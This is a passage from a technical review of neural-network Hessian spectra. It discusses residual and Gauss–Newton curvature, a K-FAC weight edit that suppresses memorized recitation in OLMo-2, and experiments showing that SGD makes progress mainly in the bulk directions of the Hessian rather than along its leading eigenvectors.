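The residual term can be heavy-tailed too. Papyan fitted a power law to part of its spectrum, computed on MNIST test images, and obtained a density exponent of 2.7. A second method, which estimates the spectrum of the matrix's logarithm and so resolves small eigenvalues better, gave 2.2. These correspond to rank exponents of about 0.59 and 0.83. Such exponents are uncertain, since two estimates for the same matrix differ this much, but both fits are inconsistent with the sharp-edged spectra of standard random matrices.

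A residual bulk does not require misaligned examples. In a network with one output and one hidden ReLU layer, f = Σ_j c_j max(0, w_j·x), the second derivatives of f link each active unit's output weight c_j to its input weights w_j and give two nonzero eigenvalues, |x| and −|x|. With 1,000 active units, the Hessian of f at a single example therefore has 2,000 nonzero eigenvalues, half of them negative. Averaging over identical copies of that example would not change them.

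This structure may also explain why the residual spectrum in VGG11 was almost symmetric around zero. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, the residual term contains only curvature between the two layers, so its eigenvalues come in pairs of opposite sign. This does not guarantee exact symmetry in a deeper network, but it shows that symmetry can arise without randomly signed examples.

### Do the two sets of experiments conflict?

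Each per-sample Hessian contains a Gauss–Newton term and a residual term, and both can differ between examples. Attributing the bulk to the residual term therefore does not rule out misalignment. Ruling it out would require evidence that the residual bulk is mostly curvature that examples share, which Papyan's subtraction of the averaged term cannot provide.

The experiments also concern different matrices. The residual term, which dominates Papyan's bulk, is zero within the ReLU layers that Zhang and colleagues studied. Their results therefore do not extend to the bulk of a whole network, and Papyan's results are not evidence against misalignment within a layer.

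Papyan also applied the knockout test to the parts of the Gauss–Newton term, and the results provide evidence for misalignment there. In a VGG11 trained on 136 CIFAR-10 images per class, subtracting the scatter within groups removed the term's main bulk. A result like this was inevitable, because the other parts have a combined rank of at most 100 for ten classes, so only the scatter can supply thousands of eigenvalues. The more informative finding is that the scatter produced larger eigenvalues than the differences between cross-class means did, so differences between images of the same class were more than a small correction.

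| Term | Shared between examples | Different between examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton | Class means produce the outliers | Scatter produces the term's main bulk |
| Residual | Not separated by these experiments | Not separated by these experiments |

In Meterez and colleagues' language model, the Gauss–Newton term alone has a heavy tail, so a heavy tail does not require the residual term. They leave a detailed study of the residual term to future work.

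The type of task may explain some of the difference from Papyan's classifiers. A language model's residual weights can average close to zero, because the same text can continue in several ways. Papyan trained his classifiers for hundreds of epochs on images with fixed labels. He found the residual term was never negligible compared with the Gauss–Newton term, contrary to an earlier suggestion that it should cancel if its weights are uncorrelated with the outputs' second derivatives.

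### Finite-sample or population misalignment?

In the language model, the Gauss–Newton tail barely changed between 10 million and 100 million tokens. This favours population misalignment, in which the same directions recur in new text.

Private directions remain possible only if their curvatures are very unequal. With one direction per token, the eigenvalue at rank 100,000 corresponds to the cutoff for the most curved 1% of tokens in the smaller sample and the most curved 0.1% in the larger one. For that eigenvalue to stay constant, the curvature at the 0.1% cutoff would have to be ten times that at the 1% cutoff, with similar ratios across the whole tail.

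Meterez and colleagues did find some extreme examples, which they linked to rare tokens and nearly inactive neurons. In separate tests of training stability, they excluded the 1% of sequences with the largest Gauss–Newton matrices after rescaling by Adam. Without this filter, a single very large step made training diverge in nearly all settings. The sample-size comparison used the same kind of rescaled matrix, so unequal curvature could have influenced it. But a few extreme sequences are much weaker evidence than a power law over several orders of magnitude, and population misalignment is the simpler explanation.

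Papyan's classifiers are less informative here because he trained a new network for each training-set size, from 10 to 5,000 images per class. In the Gauss–Newton term, the scatter bulk and the smaller cross-class bulk moved closer together as the training set grew, while the distance between the outliers and the scatter bulk changed little. Dilution at fixed parameters would have increased that distance, but retraining also changes the curvature, so the two effects cannot be separated.

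### Limits of scale

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed for per-sample Hessians limited them to simple networks and subsets of the data. For numerical stability, they also excluded the smallest eigenvalues from their exponent fits, using the leading 800 to 1,500 of about 2,500 directions for ten-class networks. Their results therefore cover the larger eigenvalues in a layer's bulk better than the smallest ones.

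Results for single layers do not simply combine into results for the whole network. In a deeper MNIST network, γ fell from about 1.39 in the analysed layer nearest the input to 1.11 in the one nearest the output. When Zhang and colleagues combined the four layers into a single Hessian, the noise covariance still followed the average of h_p², but no single power law related it to the Hessian. They also found substantial curvature between layers, where the residual term reappears.

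A larger test of misalignment could use just the leading eigenvector of each example's Gauss–Newton term, which Lanczos can find from matrix-vector products without a complete per-sample decomposition. For a network with 168 million parameters, 200 such vectors would fill about 134 gigabytes, roughly a sixth of what Meterez and colleagues stored for one spectrum. The cosines between these vectors would directly measure misalignment across all layers. The residual term would require several eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and several with negative ones per example, because a single example can have thousands of residual eigenvalues of similar size.

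## What do the bulk directions do in a trained network?

A small eigenvalue means that a short step along the corresponding eigenvector changes the average loss very little. Such a direction can still strongly affect the loss on a few examples, and many steps along it can lower the average loss. Experiments support both possibilities. Language models recite much less memorized text after an edit that removes weights along low-curvature directions, and small networks keep learning when every update stays within the bulk.

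### Memorized examples and sharp curvature

A network has memorized an example when it reproduces the training answer without using a rule that would also work on similar examples, as when it learns a wrong label for a single photograph. Merullo and colleagues cite two 2024 papers that link memorized examples to sharp curvature, one by Garg, Ravikumar and Roy and the other by Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues.

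Both papers measured how the loss curves when the input changes, whereas the Hessian measures how it curves when the weights change. For a first layer z = Wx, the input curvature is WᵀSW and the weight curvature is xxᵀ ⊗ S, where S contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to z. A large S tends to increase both, but W and x scale them differently, so sharp input curvature is only indirect evidence about weight curvature.

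Merullo and colleagues argue that each memorized example has sharp curvature along its own weight directions. Averaging over a dataset dilutes this curvature, so these directions look flat. Mechanisms that many examples share keep a moderately high average curvature. If this is right, removing weights along low-curvature directions should damage recitation more than general abilities.

### Removing low-curvature weights

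The main experiment used OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. Merullo and colleagues estimated curvature with K-FAC, which combines the average statistics of a layer's activations and gradients, on about 20 million tokens. Let u_i be the eigenvectors of the gradient matrix, with eigenvalues λ_i, and v_j those of the activation matrix, with eigenvalues μ_j. Any weight matrix W is then a sum of simple components:

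W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀWv_j.

K-FAC assigns curvature λ_iμ_j to each component. The edit keeps just enough of the highest-curvature components to account for 60% of the total curvature and sets the other coefficients C_ij to zero. It changes two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of a 32-layer network, with no further training.

The removed components still hold 40% of the estimated curvature, and there may be many of them. If the eigenvalues of a matrix with 10 million weights fell as 1/i, about 12,600 components would hold 60% of the trace, and the edit would remove the other 99.9% of components. The damage also depends on the size of each component's coefficient. In a quadratic approximation around a minimum, removing a component with curvature λ_iμ_j and coefficient C_ij raises the loss by ½λ_iμ_jC_ij², so removing a flat component with a large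 coefficient can do more damage than removing a steep one with a small coefficient.

To test recitation, Merullo and colleagues gave the model 64 tokens from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested it on the last eight tokens of well-known historical quotations. They compared K-FAC with two other edits. BalancedSubnet uses a set of memorized passages to learn which individual weights to remove. The SVD edit removes the components with the smallest singular values from a weight matrix, and needs no data.

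| Model and edit | Training text recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |

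Removing the components raised perplexity on ordinary held-out text from 19.04 to 22.84. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the loss rose by 0.18 per token. The removed components therefore also helped the model predict text it had not memorized.

The quotations are the harder test, because BalancedSubnet was not given them and left 60% of them intact in the larger model. K-FAC selects components without labelled examples of memorization, although Merullo and colleagues used such examples to choose which layers to edit.

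For the 7B model, the SVD edit worked about as well as the K-FAC edit, with slightly lower perplexity. The main language-model result is therefore weak evidence that curvature in particular identifies memorization. Merullo and colleagues suggest that large singular values may happen to coincide with high curvature, but they did not test this directly. The best SVD edit also changed a different layer, so the two edits differ in more than how they rank components.

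The evidence for curvature is stronger in image models. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the images. After the K-FAC edit, the network gave the memorized label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. An SVD edit of the same layers suppressed the memorized labels equally well, but the network then gave the correct label to only 58.9% of the mislabeled images, and its accuracy on new images was only 67.8%. A network trained without the wrong labels reached 77.2% on new images, so the K-FAC edit recovered nearly half of the lost accuracy.

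### Facts, arithmetic and reasoning

The edit affected some abilities of the 7B model much more than others.

| Task | Score after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

These ranges cover a selection of benchmarks, and the full results are less consistent. The edited model kept 93% of its score on logical deductions about seven objects and 88% on following directions, but only 40% on one test of multi-step arithmetic. The broad contrast remains. Accuracy on Boolean expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, while accuracy on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one of these problems, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original model but added 20,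 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

Rare facts suffered more than common ones. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original, while accuracy on naming a country's largest city changed little. This fits the idea that average curvature reflects how many examples use a direction. However, the ordering of facts by frequency is approximate and comes from an earlier model trained on different data.

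Arithmetic is harder to explain because the 7B model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues say their results don't show which explanation is right. They also expect some deleted memories to return after further training, and warn that K-FAC's smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unreliable. Even without retraining, the model could still recite some text, and changing where the prompt began raised the average length of exactly recited text from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

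### Flat on average, or unused?

A direction with low average curvature may be sharply curved for a few examples, slightly curved for many, or irrelevant to all of them, so low average curvature alone does not identify memorization. The weights attached to always-blank pixels are an example of the last case, since removing them has no effect. The edit shows that some of the removed components support recitation, but not what fraction do.

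The edit also does not show whether memorized examples are sharp along the removed components. Merullo and colleagues compared how strongly memorized and ordinary text activated different components. At layer 22, the flattest half of the components responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text, and the steepest tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. This comparison used only the activation eigenvectors, with no gradients or second derivatives. A direct test would compute the curvature of individual memorized passages along the removed components. If misalignment explains the result, each passage should have high curvature along a few of them, and these should differ from passage to passage.

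### Gradients point mostly along the outliers

Experiments on training usually define the bulk differently, as everything outside the k leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, where k is the number of classes. This bulk includes many directions that the K-FAC edit would keep.

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient g lies in the space spanned by the k leading Hessian eigenvectors. They computed |g_top|²/|g|², where g_top is the projection of g onto this space. In fully connected and convolutional classifiers and a ResNet-18, this fraction started small and rose close to 1 early in training. They trained the networks on small batches but computed the gradient and Hessian for these measurements on the whole training set.

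In ten-class problems, the space spanned by the ten leading eigenvectors stayed much the same after the first hundred or so steps, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated within it. The space spanned by the next ten eigenvectors changed quickly.

Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred that learning might happen almost entirely in the small, stable top space. To first order, a gradient step with learning rate η changes the loss by −η|g|². Keeping only g_top, the part of the gradient in the top space, changes it by −η|g_top|², which is nearly the same if |g_top|²/|g|² is close to 1. They supported this with a softmax classifier trained on two tight clusters of points. In the limit where each cluster shrinks to a point, the bulk eigenvalues are all zero and the gradient never leaves the top space, so the example cannot show what a bulk with nonzero curvature contributes.

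### Steps along the outliers do not lower the loss

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the inference directly. They trained three small networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD): a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a transformer on 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment. Once the average alignment passed 0.95, they continued training in three ways: with ordinary updates, with only the part of each update along the leading eigenvectors, or with only the part in the bulk. They recomputed the leading eigenvectors at every step.

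Updates along the leading eigenvectors stopped reducing the training loss and slowly increased it over long runs. Updates in the bulk directions reduced it about as well as ordinary SGD. These effects also appeared before the end of training, as the convolutional network had reached only 53% training accuracy at the switch to these updates and the transformer 69%.

The bulk part of the gradient is small but not negligible. Song and colleagues measured alignment as the unsquared ratio |g_top|/|g|. When this ratio is 0.95, the bulk part has 31% of the gradient's length and about 10% of its squared length. By the first-order argument, the leading directions should therefore provide about 90% of the reduction in loss, but in the experiment they provided none.

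### How noise hides the useful direction

Random batches cause most of this alignment when the learning rate is small. Song and colleagues found that the alignment disappeared soon after they switched from small batches to the full training set, and returned when they switched back. Small-batch and full-batch training still followed similar paths through parameter space.

Their two-parameter example shows how this happens. The average loss is ½(1000x² + y²), and the losses on the two training examples are this average plus 100xy and minus 100xy. The average Hessian has eigenvalues 1,000 and 1. The two examples' leading curvature directions are tilted 5.7° from the x-axis in opposite directions, so this is also a small case of misalignment.

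At the point (0.01, 0.5), the average gradient is (10, 0.5), almost entirely along x. But the x-direction contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while the y-direction contributes 0.125. The gradient overstates the importance of x because it multiplies each displacement by the curvature.

SGD also cannot keep x at zero, because the two examples have different gradients there. At y = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.0001, the term ±100xy moves x by 0.005 in a random direction at each step, while the average curvature shrinks x by a tenth. These effects balance when the typical size of x is about 0.011. After that, steps along x only maintain the balance, while steps along y slowly reduce the loss. If the two examples had the same Hessian and the same minimum, the noise would vanish at that minimum.

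Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, derive the condition for a general quadratic with positive eigenvalues. Let c_i be the displacement from the minimum along eigenvector i, and σ_i² the variance of the gradient noise in that direction. An update restricted to a set of eigenvectors lowers the expected loss only if

η < 2 Σ λ_i²c_i² / Σ (λ_i³c_i² + λ_iσ_i²),

with both sums over that set. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the limit is about 0.00008 for steps along x and 0.4 for steps along y. The learning rate of 0.0001 lies between them, so the x-step raises the expected loss and the y-step lowers it.

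Deng and colleagues also calculate the alignment that SGD eventually reaches at a small, fixed learning rate. The fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies in the leading directions is roughly their share of Σ λ_iσ_i², where λ_i is the eigenvalue and σ_i² the noise variance in direction i. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, this is their share of the trace. For 168 million eigenvalues falling as 1/i, the ten largest make up 15% of the trace. But if the noise variance is proportional to the eigenvalue, as Zhang and colleagues found approximately for single layers with squared error, the share depends on squared eigenvalues and rises to 94%. A gradient can therefore be strongly aligned with ten directions even when no gap separates their eigenvalues from the rest.

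The quadratic theory is a limited model of a network. It keeps the Hessian fixed and assumes that the leading directions make up a constant fraction of all directions (50 of 500 in the simulations), whereas networks have a few outliers among millions of parameters. The result also requires the loss to be still well above its minimum.

The gradient can also align with the leading Hessian directions without noise. With a large learning rate, full-batch gradient descent repeatedly overshoots along these directions, so the gradient's components along them stay large and keep changing sign. Song and colleagues repeated their test in this regime and again found that only the updates restricted to the leading directions failed to reduce the loss.

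### Stability and speed

The leading directions still affect training, mainly its stability. After 4,000 steps of SGD, *BSFA* (2025) separately scaled the part of each update along the leading eigenvectors and the part in the bulk. Smaller steps along the leading eigenvectors made convergence smoother, while changing the size of the bulk steps markedly changed its speed.

Removing the leading part of each update is riskier when done from the start of training. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks trained only in the bulk often matched or exceeded the test accuracy of SGD, but many runs diverged early at larger learning rates. Song and colleagues found a likely reason: bulk updates increased the largest eigenvalue faster than SGD did, whereas updates along the leading eigenvectors reduced it. The leading part of an update may therefore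 help keep training stable by lowering curvature.

Song and colleagues measured only training loss in their main experiment, so it doesn't show whether bulk updates learn general patterns or memorize the 5,000 training images. The test accuracies of the bulk-only networks suggest that the updates do more than memorize. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports a similar result for training in which several workers update separate copies of a network and periodically average them. Keeping only the bulk part of the averaged update worked as well as keeping all of it, and sometimes slightly better.

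Common optimizers already favour the bulk. Song and colleagues calculated an effective learning rate for each subspace, defined as the distance the optimizer moves against the gradient divided by the gradient's length. The table gives averages over the first 1,000 steps for the sentiment transformer, using full-batch gradients.

| Optimizer | Along leading eigenvectors | In the bulk |
|---|---|---|
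| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

Momentum sums past gradients, giving older ones less weight. With the setting used here, it can multiply a constant gradient by 10, but gradients that alternate in sign mostly cancel. Oscillation along steep directions and steady movement along shallow ones would therefore produce the difference in the second row. Across the settings tested, optimizers with higher effective rates in the bulk trained faster, but this is a correlation, and Adam also differs from gradient descent in other ways.

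### How much of the bulk does training need?

The success of bulk-only training may depend on only some of the bulk directions. Removing ten directions from a network with a million parameters still leaves 999,990.

AliAhmad and Shukla (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, studied networks trained to satisfy equations such as those for heat flow and waves. At each step, they ranked the Hessian's eigenvectors by their share of the gradient's squared length instead of by their curvature, and kept enough of them to reach a chosen fraction of the total. Training within this small subspace matched ordinary training when a line search set the step length. The chosen fractions were very close to 1, and a lower one could discard the small bulk components that reduce the loss. Because the subspace changes between steps, it can also cover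 many directions over a whole run.

*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) gives separate evidence of directions that training barely uses. The training Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a network's final parameters with respect to its initial ones. Its "bulk" consists of the directions in which a small change to the initial parameters reappears almost unchanged after training. Training restricted to a subspace of this bulk made no progress unless the subspace had about 4,000 dimensions, while about 300 dimensions were enough in the directions where training shrinks initial differences. The Jacobian's bulk and the Hessian's bulk are different sets of directions, so this result does not contradict those of Song and colleagues.

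### The remaining loss in the tail

Dividing a network's directions into outliers and bulk says nothing about how progress is distributed within the bulk. Meterez and colleagues measured this in their 168-million-parameter language model by starting a Lanczos probe from the gradient instead of a random vector. For a quadratic with positive eigenvalues, the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum is

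Σ (u_i·g)² / 2λ_i,

where u_i is the i-th eigenvector of the Hessian. In the two-parameter example, this formula gives 0.05 for x and 0.125 for y, as before.

After rescaling by Adam, fits of (u_i·g)²/λ_i ∝ i^(−b) to the resolvable part of the tail gave b between 0.1 and 0.2 for the Gauss–Newton term and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the Hessian at the end of training. The Gauss–Newton result is easier to interpret because the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, for which the formula does not give a distance from a minimum.

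With b = 0.15, each tenfold range of ranks holds about seven times as much of the remaining loss as the range before it. The squared gradient, by contrast, falls as i^(−1.11) when the eigenvalues have a rank exponent of 0.96, so each tenfold range holds only about 78% as much of it as the one before. Most of the remaining loss in the measured tail therefore lies at high ranks, where individual gradient components are small.

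"Remaining loss" here means the loss an optimizer could remove if the quadratic approximation held all the way to its minimum. The approximation is fairly good late in training: from the final checkpoints, it predicted the actual decrease in loss to within 10% over a further 5.8% to 10% of the training budget. The longest period tested was 10% of the budget. This does not show that the approximation holds over the much longer distances needed to reach the minimum along very flat directions.

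The measured exponents also conflict with the common assumption in optimization theory that b is greater than 1. That assumption keeps the total remaining loss finite even with infinitely many directions. When b is below 1, the total depends on where the tail ends, and the probes could not resolve that endpoint.

Sampling error could account for part of this nearly even spread. A gradient averaged over N tokens contains a random error, and if the model's predictions are well calibrated, the error's variance along a Gauss–Newton eigenvector u_i is about λ_i/N. The error therefore adds about 1/N to (u_i·g)²/λ_i at every rank, which pushes b towards 0. If the gradient used 10 million tokens, as the matrix-vector products did, this would add about 0.5 to the estimated remaining loss over 10 million directions. Computing gradients on two separate samples and multiplying their components along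 each eigenvector would remove most of this bias.
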